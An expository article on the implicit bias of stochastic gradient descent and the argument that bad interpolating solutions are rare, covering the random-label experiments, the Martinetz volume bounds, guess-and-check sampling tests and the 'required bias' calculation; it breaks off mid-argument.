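# The implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent and the rarity of bad solutions that fit the training data

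## Background: many networks fit the same data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights match the examples perfectly. Only some of these settings also work on new examples. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually finds settings that do, and researchers have disagreed for about a decade over why. One explanation is that SGD has a built-in tendency towards good settings, called its implicit bias. Another is that bad settings are so rare that even an algorithm without such a tendency would miss them.

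### Errors and solutions

Take a network that sorts images into classes. Write $w$ for the full list of its weights and $h_w$ for the classifier that those weights produce. The set of all allowed lists is the weight space, and every point in it is one complete network. Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the training error is the fraction that the network gets wrong:

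$$E_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : h_w(x_i) \neq y_i\,\}$$

The true error $E(w)$ is the probability that the network is wrong on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for real photographs, so experimenters estimate it with the test error, the fraction of examples kept out of training that the network gets wrong. With 10,000 test images, the estimate is usually within a percentage point of the true error.

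An interpolating solution is a $w$ with zero training error. Many papers call it an interpolator or a global minimum. "Overparameterized" loosely means that a network has more weights than training examples. Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, use a stricter definition, which requires that the interpolating solutions fill a region of non-zero volume in weight space for almost every training set of size $n$. This condition is easier to meet in classification, because a small change to the weights usually leaves every predicted label unchanged. The stricter definition matters because the argument examined here is about shares of that volume.

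### Gradient descent

Training error is a poor guide for an algorithm that works by small steps. It is a count, so it stays flat under most small changes and then jumps. Practitioners therefore minimize a smooth substitute, the loss $L(w)$. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the usual choice is the logistic loss, which Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes as

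$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i f_w(x_i)}\right)$$

where $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's raw numerical output. An example adds little to the loss when the output has the right sign and a large size.

Gradient descent starts from randomly drawn weights $w_0$, the initialization, and repeatedly takes a step downhill:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{t-1})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. SGD replaces the full gradient with an average over a small random batch $B_t$ of examples:

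$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell_i(w_{t-1})$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ alone. This is much cheaper per step, and it makes the path noisy. For a sense of scale, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image networks with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, which they lowered to 0.01 after 150 passes through the data and to 0.001 after 250. Their 350 passes over 50,000 images come to roughly 137,000 updates.

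These formulas do not include the true error. SGD uses only the training loss, so something other than the training loss must explain any success on new data.

### The random-label experiment

In 2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* showed how little a perfect fit to the training data guarantees. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The training set has 50,000 images, so the network had about 33 weights per image. They used no explicit regularizers, the extra terms and tricks that engineers add to keep a network simple. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

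They then replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained the same network again with the same settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Training time rose only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

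This was a problem for classical learning theory, which explains generalization with uniform bounds. Such a bound guarantees that, with high probability, training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. It works when the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, but large networks can fit them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their network had. A class this flexible can also contain a function that labels all the training images correctly and all the test images wrongly. A uniform bound has to cover that function too, so it gives no useful guarantee for the network that scored 85.75%.

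One reply is that SGD may reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the network can express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of that part the effective capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that the reply fails, at least in its simple form, because training on random labels left almost no training error. If SGD could reach only simple functions, that error would have been high.

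Some networks that fit the real labels also generalize poorly. Liu and colleagues trained the same network to 100% accuracy on CIFAR10's true labels from two different initializations, and test accuracy was 84.8% from one and 56.0% from the other. The random-label experiment could not show this, because every solution that fits random labels is equally useless.

In the 2016 results, a plain fully connected network with about 1.7 million weights, also trained by SGD without regularizers, fitted the same true labels perfectly but reached only 52.39% test accuracy. The learning rates differed, but a gap of 33 points is hard to attribute to SGD alone. The architecture, meaning how the network's units are connected, also matters a great deal.

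### Three points and too many curves

A much smaller case shows why the data cannot pick the solution. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model is a cubic polynomial, which has four coefficients to adjust. The straight line $y = x$ passes through all three points. So does the curve

$$y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$$

because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. Both have zero training error, yet at $x = 3$ the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Multiply the extra term by any number $c$ and the result is another perfect fit. Most people would bet on the line, but that bet rests on what they expect of the world, since the three points are equally compatible with every value of $c$.

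Zhang and colleagues worked out which solution SGD returns for models like this one, where the output is a weighted sum of fixed features (here $1, x, x^2, x^3$). Each update adds a multiple of one training example's features to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a combination of the training examples' features, and exactly one interpolating solution has that form. It is the one with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the three points, it is the curve with $c = -1/7$, which gives about 2.14 at $x = 3$ and is neither the line nor the wild curve. This preference for a small norm is an implicit bias, because the loss contains no term for the norm. The result also depends on the starting point. If SGD starts at the coefficients of the curve with $c = 1$, the loss is already zero and the weights never change.

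A solution with a smaller norm is evidently not always better. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images differently, and the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. Neural networks are also not the only models that can fit their training data perfectly and still generalize well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces this behaviour in simple linear models and attributes it to soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions without forbidding the rest.

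### The argument from rarity

Uniform bounds require that no bad solution exist. Martinetz and Martinetz propose allowing bad solutions as long as they are rare. They call an interpolating solution bad if its true error exceeds the best achievable error by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. The share of bad solutions is their volume divided by the volume of all interpolating solutions. They define volume using the uniform measure on a sphere, because in the networks they study, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the predictions.

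The argument then has two premises.

1. Bad solutions are a tiny share of the interpolating solutions. Martinetz and Martinetz prove that, under certain conditions, the share shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.
2. SGD has no exponentially strong preference for bad solutions.

It follows that SGD almost always lands on a good one.

The inference is sound, and it does not require SGD to pick an interpolating solution at random. Suppose SGD's chance of ending on a bad solution is at most $B$ times the share of the volume that bad solutions occupy. If that share is one in a million and $B$ is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a thousand. SGD may therefore be heavily biased toward bad solutions and still rarely end on one, provided $B$ does not grow as fast as the share shrinks.

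The second premise has much less support than the first. Martinetz and Martinetz offer it in their discussion, without a theorem, and they acknowledge that the initialization, the shape of the loss and the learning rate all influence where SGD ends up. They argue that SGD "would have to exhibit an 'exponential' bias" towards the few bad solutions to land among them consistently. That is correct, but exponentially strong biases are common in optimizers. In their own experiments with large image networks, random drawing took several million attempts to find weights that fitted at most twenty images. SGD is designed to find weights that fit the training data, and its bias towards them is so strong that it routinely fits 50,000 images.

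The premise therefore has to be read as a claim only about which solutions SGD tends to find among those that already fit the training data. That claim is plausible, since being wrong on new data does not lower the loss. But SGD might be biased towards some other property, such as closeness to its starting point, and in some settings most solutions with that property might be bad.

### The rival explanation

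The older view is that solutions that generalize well are rare, and that networks generalize because the optimizer finds them. Vardi writes that many solutions fit the training data, "but most of them do not generalize well", and that gradient-based training seems to be biased toward the ones that do. An early version of this view appears in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), which argues from experiments that something other than the size of a network limits what it learns, and suggests that training implicitly keeps the norm of the weights small. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still describe implicit bias as the prevailing explanation.

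The competing claim, that networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill most of the volume, is called the volume hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) argues that good solutions have larger basins of attraction, the regions from which training leads to them, and that the choice of optimizer explains only small differences in quality. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) likewise argues that "high dimensionality crushes bad minima into dust". It also raises the persistent question of what "volume" should mean when a network's weights can be rescaled without changing the function it computes.

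An obvious way to test the volume hypothesis is to draw weights at random until a draw fits the training data. This procedure, called random sampling or "guess and check", uses no gradients, so it lacks SGD's implicit bias. If the hypothesis is right, randomly sampled networks should do about as well on new data as those trained by SGD, but if SGD's bias is what makes networks generalize, they should do clearly worse. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, made this comparison on small training sets and found similar test accuracy. Later experiments cast doubt on that result, and Pakman and colleagues have since found that SGD does better than random sampling on very small training sets, but that its advantage generally shrinks as the data grow.

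## How the share of bad solutions shrinks with more data

Each training example rules out the classifiers that get it wrong, so inaccurate classifiers are more likely to be ruled out than accurate ones. Martinetz and Martinetz use this to support the first premise of the argument from rarity, that bad solutions are a tiny share of the interpolating solutions. Their short derivation has two weaknesses. It bounds a ratio of averages, although the argument requires a bound on an average of ratios, and the bound contains a factor that can be astronomically large.

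### The chance of fitting the data by luck

Fix one setting of the weights $w$ before drawing any training data. It gets a random example right with probability $1 - E(w)$, so it gets $n$ independent examples right with probability

$$(1 - E(w))^n$$

With two classes, a classifier no better than a coin flip has a true error of 0.5 and fits about one in a million training sets of 20 examples. A classifier with a true error of 0.05 fits 36% of them.

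Martinetz and Martinetz move from one classifier to all of them by introducing the density of classifiers, $D(E)$, where $D(E)\,dE$ is the volume of weight settings with a true error between $E$ and $E + dE$. An experimenter can estimate its shape by drawing weights at random, say a million times, and plotting a histogram of the errors. Because this involves no training, the density depends on the architecture, the task and the measure on the weights, but not on the training set or the optimizer.

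Let $E_{\min}$ be the lowest true error that any weight setting achieves, and let $\omega_\varepsilon(S)$ be the volume of bad solutions for the training set $S$. The main theorem gives the average of this volume over all training sets of size $n$, which the angle brackets denote:

$$\langle \omega_\varepsilon(S) \rangle = \int_{E_{\min}+\varepsilon}^{1} (1-E)^n\, D(E)\, dE$$

Each high-error weight setting counts as 1 if it fits the training set and 0 otherwise, so its average over training sets is $(1-E)^n$, the probability that it fits. Summing these averages over all high-error settings gives the integral. This works even though similar networks tend to fit the same training sets, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the mean volume of all interpolating solutions, $\langle \omega(S) \rangle$.

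The approach goes back to the statistical physics of learning. In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) showed that learning curves for an ensemble of networks depend only on how generalization ability is distributed before learning. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues later did a similar calculation for finite sets of functions in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. They grouped the functions by error $E$ and multiplied the number in each group by $(1-E)^n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, to get the average number of inaccurate functions that still fit the data.

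Random labels make a good check on the formula. If the labels of a two-class problem are assigned by fair coin flips, every classifier has a true error of 0.5, so the density is a single spike at that value. Each new example then halves the volume of classifiers that fit the data, but those that remain still have a true error of 0.5, so more data brings no improvement. This agrees with the random-label experiment, in which the network fitted all the training labels but did no better than chance on new data.

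### The bound, and an example with two kinds of classifier

The volume of good solutions shrinks with $n$ as well, so the question is which volume shrinks faster. Write $g$ for the share of all weight settings whose true error is less than $\varepsilon/2$ above $E_{\min}$. Each of these settings fits $n$ examples with probability at least $(1 - E_{\min} - \varepsilon/2)^n$. A setting whose error is at least $\varepsilon$ above the minimum fits them with probability at most $(1 - E_{\min} - \varepsilon)^n$, which is smaller by a factor of at least $e^{\varepsilon n/2}$. The accurate settings start with only a share $g$ of the volume, and therefore

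$$\frac{\langle \omega_\varepsilon(S) \rangle}{\langle \omega(S) \rangle} \;\le\; \frac{1}{g}\, e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$$

The number of weights does not appear in this bound. A network with a hundred times as many weights has the same bound if its density of classifiers has the same shape, so the result could apply to heavily overparameterized networks where uniform bounds give no useful guarantee.

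Suppose there are only two kinds of classifier. One weight setting in a million has a true error of 0.05, and the rest have a true error of 0.5. The mean volumes, as fractions of the whole weight space, then change as follows.

| Training examples | Volume with error 0.05 | Volume with error 0.5 | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.0 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | $6.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.9% |
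| 20 | $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 73% |
| 30 | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.4% |
| 40 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.0007% |

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the good classifiers by $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. The odds start at a million to one against them and become even when $1.9^n$ reaches a million, between the 21st and the 22nd example. The share of fitting classifiers that are bad falls from almost all to almost none between ten examples before that point and ten examples after it.

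If the good share is $10^{-100}$ instead, the odds improve at the same rate, but the crossover comes only near $n = 359$. At $n = 300$ the bad solutions still outnumber the good ones by more than $10^{16}$ to one, so someone who stopped there would see no hint of the change. At $n = 370$ the bad solutions make up only 0.07% of those that fit the data.

The general bound is looser than this exact calculation. With $\varepsilon = 0.45$ and $g = 10^{-6}$, it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until there are 62 examples. Part of the looseness comes from using $\varepsilon/2$ as the cut-off for a good classifier. Martinetz and Martinetz prove the same result for a cut-off of $\varepsilon/a$ with any $a > 1$, where the exponent becomes $(1 - 1/a)\,\varepsilon n$. A stricter cut-off (larger $a$) makes the bound decay faster but usually also makes $g$ smaller.

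### How small the good share can be

The bound becomes informative once

$$n > \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{g}$$

The number of training examples needed grows only with $\log(1/g)$, so even if the share $g$ of good solutions is one in a million, this adds few examples. But $g$ can be exponentially small in the number of weights. In that case $\log(1/g)$ grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the old rule that a model needs more examples than weights applies again.

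Suppose, for example, that a linear rule with $N$ weights determines the correct labels and that the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The error of another linear classifier is then the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180 degrees, so an error below 0.05 requires an angle below 9 degrees. Such small angles are rare when $N$ is large, because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The share of directions within an angle $\theta$ shrinks roughly like $(\sin\theta)^N$, which for 9 degrees is around $10^{-80}$ with 100 weights and around $10^{-800}$ with 1,000. If all the other classifiers had an error of 0.5, the crossover would come at about 2.9 examples per weight, and the many classifiers with intermediate error make it come later. A linear classifier with fewer examples than weights is therefore below the crossover.

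Deep networks can behave in the same way. In *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines*, Li and Saad (2017) took a deep network with random weights as the correct rule and calculated the volume of networks at each error relative to it. The volume near the correct rule was again exponentially small in the total number of weights. After multiplying by the same factor $(1-E)^n$, they found that typical solutions needed far more than ten examples per weight to generalize well, whereas real data sets usually supply far less than one. Li and Saad suggest that networks trained on realistic data may therefore occupy a small and highly biased part of the function space, unlike the typical functions in their calculation. However, a rule made from random weights has no simple structure, and $g$ may be much larger for simpler rules, since random weights tend to produce simple functions.

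The crossover can also come much earlier than $\log(1/g)$ suggests, because it depends on the errors of the bad classifiers too. Haussler and colleagues give an example with $N$ yes-or-no inputs, where each candidate rule answers "yes" only if every input on its list is "yes". If the correct rule is to answer "yes" always, it is one of about $2^N$ candidates, so $g$ is about $2^{-N}$. Yet roughly $\log_2 N$ examples are enough to identify it, because most of the wrong rules have long lists and fail on almost every example. For networks with $N$ weights that can only be $+1$ or $-1$, their bound on the error guarantees perfect generalization only above 1.448 examples per weight, where it drops suddenly from a substantial value to zero. Whether bad solutions are rare at a given $n$ thus depends on the whole density of classifiers, which cannot be determined from the size of the network.

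### A ratio of averages is not an average ratio

A network is trained on one training set, so the relevant quantity is the share of bad solutions for that set, $\phi_\varepsilon(S) = \omega_\varepsilon(S)/\omega(S)$, or its average over training sets. The bound instead covers the average bad volume divided by the average total volume, which can differ widely from the average share. Suppose that half of all training sets leave 1,000 units of volume of interpolating solutions, one of them bad, and the other half leave a single unit, which is bad. The ratio of the averages is then 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, while the average share is just over 50%.

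An exact identity connects the two quantities. Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz (2024), in *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes*, write it as

$$\frac{\langle \omega_\varepsilon \rangle}{\langle \omega \rangle} = \langle \phi_\varepsilon \rangle + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\phi_\varepsilon,\, \omega)}{\langle \omega \rangle}$$

where the covariance is positive if training sets that leave more volume also tend to leave a larger bad share. If the covariance is zero or positive, the average share is no larger than the ratio of averages, and the exponential bound carries over to it. This is the condition of "no negative correlation". It also yields a statement about single training sets: the share exceeds a given level $\gamma$ with probability at most $\frac{1}{\gamma g}e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$.

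Martinetz and Martinetz give a reason to expect the condition to hold but do not prove it. Their argument concerns the curve of average bad volume against the total volume of interpolating solutions, which starts at zero and ends where every weight setting fits. If the curve is convex, the condition holds. Their bound rules out a curve that is concave throughout, so the condition could fail only if the curve had a more complicated shape. They call this suggestive and leave open which classifiers and tasks satisfy the condition.

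The ratio of averages can be far from the average bad share, as a small change to the two-value example shows. Suppose that all the good classifiers are wrong on the same 5% of inputs, while the bad ones are wrong on unrelated halves of the inputs. The density of classifiers is the same as before, and so is the ratio of averages, 0.4% at $n = 30$. But a training set of 30 examples contains none of the inputs in that 5% only 21% of the time. In the other 79% of cases, every good classifier gets at least one training example wrong, so all the remaining solutions are bad. The average bad share is therefore about 79%, and it rises towards 100% as the training set grows.

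Mislabelled examples and overlapping classes create this situation, because the best classifiers all get the same training examples wrong. A network avoids the problem only if enough of its weight settings fit those examples and remain accurate everywhere else.

Physicists distinguish two ways of averaging the volume of solutions over training sets. The annealed average, which is easier to calculate, averages the volume and then takes the logarithm. The quenched average takes the logarithm first and describes a typical case. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, explains that the volume is a product of many random factors, one for each training example. A few training sets with enormous volumes can therefore dominate the annealed average and pull it far above the most probable value. In an example from *Statistical physics of inference* (2015),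 a large system almost certainly has a free energy (minus the logarithm of the volume, suitably scaled) of 2, but the annealed calculation gives 1. Li and Saad note that the annealed approximation is qualitatively right for large data sets when some network matches the correct rule perfectly, but may fail when none does.

If a perfect classifier exists, the condition is in fact unnecessary. Weight settings with a true error of zero fit every training set, so the total volume of interpolating solutions can never fall below theirs. Martinetz and colleagues use this fixed floor to prove that

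$$\langle \phi_\varepsilon \rangle \le R\, e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

where $R$ is the volume of all imperfect classifiers divided by the volume of the perfect ones. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) reaches a high-probability guarantee for random sampling by a different route. If a random draw matches the correct rule with probability $p$, guess and check will probably stop within a few multiples of $1/p$ draws. It has then chosen from a short list of candidates, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of that list. In both results the old difficulty remains in a new place, because $R$ and $1/p$ can be exponentially large.

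Martinetz and colleagues tried their bound on two classes of points in a disc, which a straight line through the centre can separate. About 1% of all directions for the line separate the classes perfectly, so $R$ is about 98. They asked how many examples are needed to keep the chance of an error rate above 0.1 to at most 25%. A classical uniform bound requires 363 examples and the new bound requires 60, but in 10,000 training runs about 8 were enough. With a polynomial classifier of 65 weights, the uniform bound rose to 8,592 examples, while the number needed in the training runs rose only to about 16. These runs used the perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights after each mistake, so they confirm that the classifiers learned from few examples but don't directly measure the volume of bad solutions.

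### Tests by random sampling

Martinetz and Martinetz used guess and check to estimate the volumes themselves. Their networks had no bias terms, and each unit left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative ones by 0.1. They drew the weights uniformly from the sphere that defines volume in their theory.

The first task was to separate two overlapping clouds of points in 10 dimensions, with one Gaussian distribution for each class. The overlap puts the lowest possible error at 2.28%. They compared three networks:

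- one hidden layer of 10 units, with 120 weights;
- one hidden layer of 100 units, with 1,200 weights;
- ten hidden layers of 10 units each, with 1,020 weights.

For each network, they first estimated the density of classifiers from a million random draws, with 10,000 test points per draw. Then they drew a training set, sampled weights until one setting fitted it, and measured that setting's error. They repeated this 1,000 times for each value of $n$, with a new training set each time.

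With the 120-weight network and 30 examples, more than 75% of the random interpolating solutions had an error below 0.2, and only one in 1,000 had an error slightly above 0.4. The network with ten times as many weights gave nearly identical results, which the theory predicts because its density of classifiers had nearly the same shape. For both networks, the average error almost exactly matched the value calculated from the density, which means the correlation was close to zero.

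The deep network's density, by contrast, had a tall spike at 0.5, because many random weight settings give the same answer for every input. Such classifiers fit training sets that contain only one class, as half of all two-example training sets do. These training sets have both a large volume of interpolating solutions and a large share of bad ones, so the two are positively correlated and the bound holds by a comfortable margin. Sampling became too slow beyond 22 examples.

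The results were similar for real images of handwritten 1s and 2s from MNIST, a standard dataset. One network had no hidden layer and 1,568 weights, and the other had 10 hidden units and 7,860 weights. With 24 training images, about 75% of each network's random solutions had a test error below 0.2. The average errors again matched the calculated values.

The largest test used VGG19, an image network with 140 million weights, and ResNet18, with 11.2 million. The task was to tell motorcycles from aeroplanes in photographs from the Caltech101 collection, with at most 10 training images per class. For each training set size, Martinetz and Martinetz collected 100 random interpolating solutions. At 10 images per class, VGG19's solutions averaged 75% test accuracy, and ResNet18's did worse despite the network being less than a tenth of the size. In earlier work, VGG19 trained by SGD reached 95%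 with 20 images per class. The claim that random solutions would also reach 95% rests on what Martinetz and Martinetz describe as a rough extrapolation.

These experiments support the formula, but only in the easy cases that random sampling can test. Observing the crossover requires finding interpolating solutions there, and the number of draws this takes grows at least in proportion to $1/g$. In the two-value example with $g = 10^{-6}$ and 30 examples, finding one takes about 4.6 million draws, which is feasible. With $g = 10^{-100}$, no computer could ever make enough draws. So guess and check has shown good solutions taking over only on tasks where good classifiers were fairly common from the start. The Gaussian experiment was also a weak test of the correlation condition. At 30 examples, about half of the training sets contain no point that the best classifier gets wrong, and the random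 solutions were still so far from the minimum error that a few shared mistakes hardly mattered.

### Learning curves of trained networks

If every interpolating solution were equally likely, and if the ratio of averages were a good stand-in for the average ratio, the density of classifiers would determine the whole learning curve. Write $V_n$ for the mean volume of interpolating solutions with $n$ training examples, which follows from the density. The average true error is then the share of this volume that one more example removes:

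$$\langle E_n \rangle = 1 - \frac{V_{n+1}}{V_n}$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $(1-E)^n$ narrows the distribution of true error among interpolating solutions, so that nearly all of them have almost the same error as the typical interpolator. Pakman and colleagues measured this narrowing directly in networks with two-valued weights, at 30, 300 and 600 training examples.

Nobody can measure the density of a large network far out in its tail, so Martinetz and colleagues assumed a simple form for it. In their model the density rises as a power of the distance from $E_{\min}$ and falls as a power of the distance from 1. The learning curve then becomes

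$$\langle E_n \rangle = E_{\min} + \frac{E_0 - E_{\min}}{1 + n/\eta}$$

where $E_0$ is the error of random guessing, 0.9 with ten classes, and $\eta$ is the number of examples that halves the distance to $E_{\min}$. They fitted $E_{\min}$ and $\eta$ to networks that a gradient-based optimizer had trained to zero training error, with 50 runs for each of up to 17 training-set sizes between 10 and 60,000. MLP3 and MLP8 in the table are fully connected networks with three and eight layers.

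| Data | Network | Weights | Fitted $E_{\min}$ | Fitted $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 0.0035 | 65 |
| MNIST | ResNet101 | 42.5 million | 0.003 | 60 |
| CIFAR10 | MLP3 | 12.8 million | 0.363 | 4,700 |
| CIFAR10 | MLP8 | 40.5 million | 0.360 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 0.095 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet101 | 42.5 million | 0.067 | 3,700 |

The task matters far more than the number of weights. ResNet18 needs about 60 times as many examples on CIFAR10 as on MNIST to get halfway to its minimum error, but making the network almost four times larger changes $\eta$ by less than 10%.

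The fitted model also suggests how rare good classifiers might be before training. For ResNet18 on MNIST, it implies that about one weight setting in $10^{69}$ comes within five percentage points of the minimum error. This figure is only illustrative, because a curve fitted to average errors is a poor guide to such an extreme tail. Still, it shows that learning can be fast even when the share $g$ of good weight settings is tiny, because $\log(1/g)$ is only about 160, compared with 11.2 million weights.

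The good fit is weak evidence that the optimizer behaves like a random draw, because the formula assumes this. Haussler and colleagues point out that classical uniform bounds also fall at nearly $1/n$ when a perfect classifier exists, so a curve of this shape is not distinctive. On CIFAR10, networks trained on few examples made fewer errors than the formula predicts. Martinetz and colleagues attribute the gap to their simplified density and to the approximations behind the curve, but an optimizer that prefers good solutions would produce a gap in the same direction.

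## How strong a bias would be needed to reach bad solutions

Even if bad solutions are rare, SGD could reach them if it favoured them strongly enough to offset their rarity. The required factor, called the required bias, is easy to calculate and grows exponentially with the size of the training set. But factors this large are common in high-dimensional spaces, so the size of the required bias alone does not rule out bad solutions.

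### The required bias

Fix one training set, and suppose that SGD always reaches zero training error on it. Let $\phi$ be the share of bad solutions and $p$ the probability that SGD ends on one. A random choice among the interpolating solutions would end on a bad one with probability $\phi$, so SGD has to favour them by the factor

$$B = \frac{p}{\phi}$$

$B$ is also SGD's average density on the bad solutions, relative to a uniform choice. Its average relative density on the good solutions is $(1-p)/(1-\phi)$. If $\phi$ is one in a million and SGD ends on a bad solution half the time, $B$ is 500,000 and the relative density on good solutions is about 0.5. SGD's average density is then about a million times higher on bad solutions than on good ones. Even for SGD to end on a bad solution only 1% of the time, $B$ would have to be 10,000.

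Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, write the same relation in logarithms, which separates the two influences:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = \log\frac{\text{volume of bad}}{\text{volume of good}} + \log\frac{\text{average density on bad}}{\text{average density on good}}$$

In the example, the volume term is $-13.8$ and the density term is $+13.8$, so the odds are even. Scherlis and Belrose measure volume by the distribution of the initial weights, so the density term is zero before training and the optimizer causes any later change. They describe a modest version of the volume hypothesis in which the volume term still outweighs the density term when training ends.

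Beyond the crossover, if the correlation condition holds, the share of bad solutions falls at least as fast as $e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$, so the required bias must grow at least as fast as $e^{\varepsilon n/2}$. In the earlier example with two kinds of classifier, an SGD that fails half the time would need the following bias.

| Training examples | Bad share | Required bias for $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
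| 20 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 116 |
| 40 | 0.0007% | 71,000 |
| 50 | 0.000001% | 43 million |

Past the crossover, each new example multiplies the required bias by about 1.9. At 20 examples the required bias is below 1, so getting the failure rate down to even one half would take some preference for good solutions.

Martinetz and Martinetz give no formula for their "exponential" bias, but this growth is the natural reading.

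### Large factors are common in many dimensions

A factor of 500,000 sounds prohibitive, but it looks different when measured as information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between SGD's density and the uniform density, taken over the solutions SGD finds. For given values of $p$ and $\phi$, it is at least

$$p\,\log\frac{p}{\phi} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-\phi}$$

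SGD attains this minimum if it chooses evenly within each group. With $\phi = 10^{-6}$ and $p = 0.5$, the minimum is about 6.2 nats, or 9 bits, which is the information needed to pick one item out of about 500. Spread over a million weights, that is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per weight. As the number of training examples increases, the minimum grows only linearly, while $B$ grows exponentially.

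Volume in many dimensions behaves the same way. Shrinking a region by 1% along each of 1,000 directions reduces its volume to $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of its original value. An algorithm that always lands in the smaller region has a probability density there about 23,000 times that of a uniform choice from the larger one, even though each weight has moved only slightly. With a million directions, this factor has more than 4,000 digits.

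Gradient descent routinely produces ratios of this kind. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature $h$ shrinks like $e^{-ht}$ over training time $t$. Probability therefore concentrates exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that SGD does not sample evenly on small scales, so they adopt the weaker hypothesis that the total probability of each low-loss region is proportional to its volume, even if the density inside the region is uneven.

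The ratio can even be unbounded, as in the cubic example from the background section. There, SGD started from zero weights always returns the curve with $c = -1/7$, which is a single point on a line of interpolating solutions.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, study regression without noise, where some setting of the network reproduces the correct rule exactly. They prove that, with enough examples, the imperfect solutions have zero volume among those that fit. The number of examples needed is at most the number of weights, minus the dimension of the set of perfect solutions, plus one. Beyond that number, any random choice that has a density on the interpolating solutions gives a perfect network with probability 1, so no finite bias could lead to a bad one. SGD's results may not have such a density,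 because SGD might settle in particular subregions, so Yoshida and colleagues tested the theorem on deep linear networks with random sampling.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that the basins around good solutions had at least $10^{10,000}$ times the volume of those around bad ones. In a network with a million weights, a 2.3% difference in width along every direction is enough to produce that ratio, because the differences multiply. In the same way, a small bias along each direction can produce a strong overall preference for some solutions over others. The reported ratio also compares individual basins, whereas the share of bad solutions depends on their combined volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a solution with a small basin can still be the expected outcome if it belongs to the class with the largest total volume.

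### The direction of the bias

SGD can have an exponentially strong preference among solutions that all fit the training data. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, found that gradient descent on simple linear problems reaches a better solution than all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolating solutions. This preference is for good solutions, so it does not weaken the argument from rarity. But it shows that the argument cannot assume SGD has no exponential bias, and must explain why the bias would not favour bad solutions.

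The best available reason is that being wrong on new data does not lower the training loss. This can be made exact for a preference that is entirely blind to the true error. Imagine drawing SGD's preference at random from a large family. Each member may be extremely narrow, and may even return a single point, but averaged over the family every interpolating solution is equally likely. The average of $p$ over the family is then $\phi$. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of preferences that lead to bad solutions with probability $p$ or more is at most

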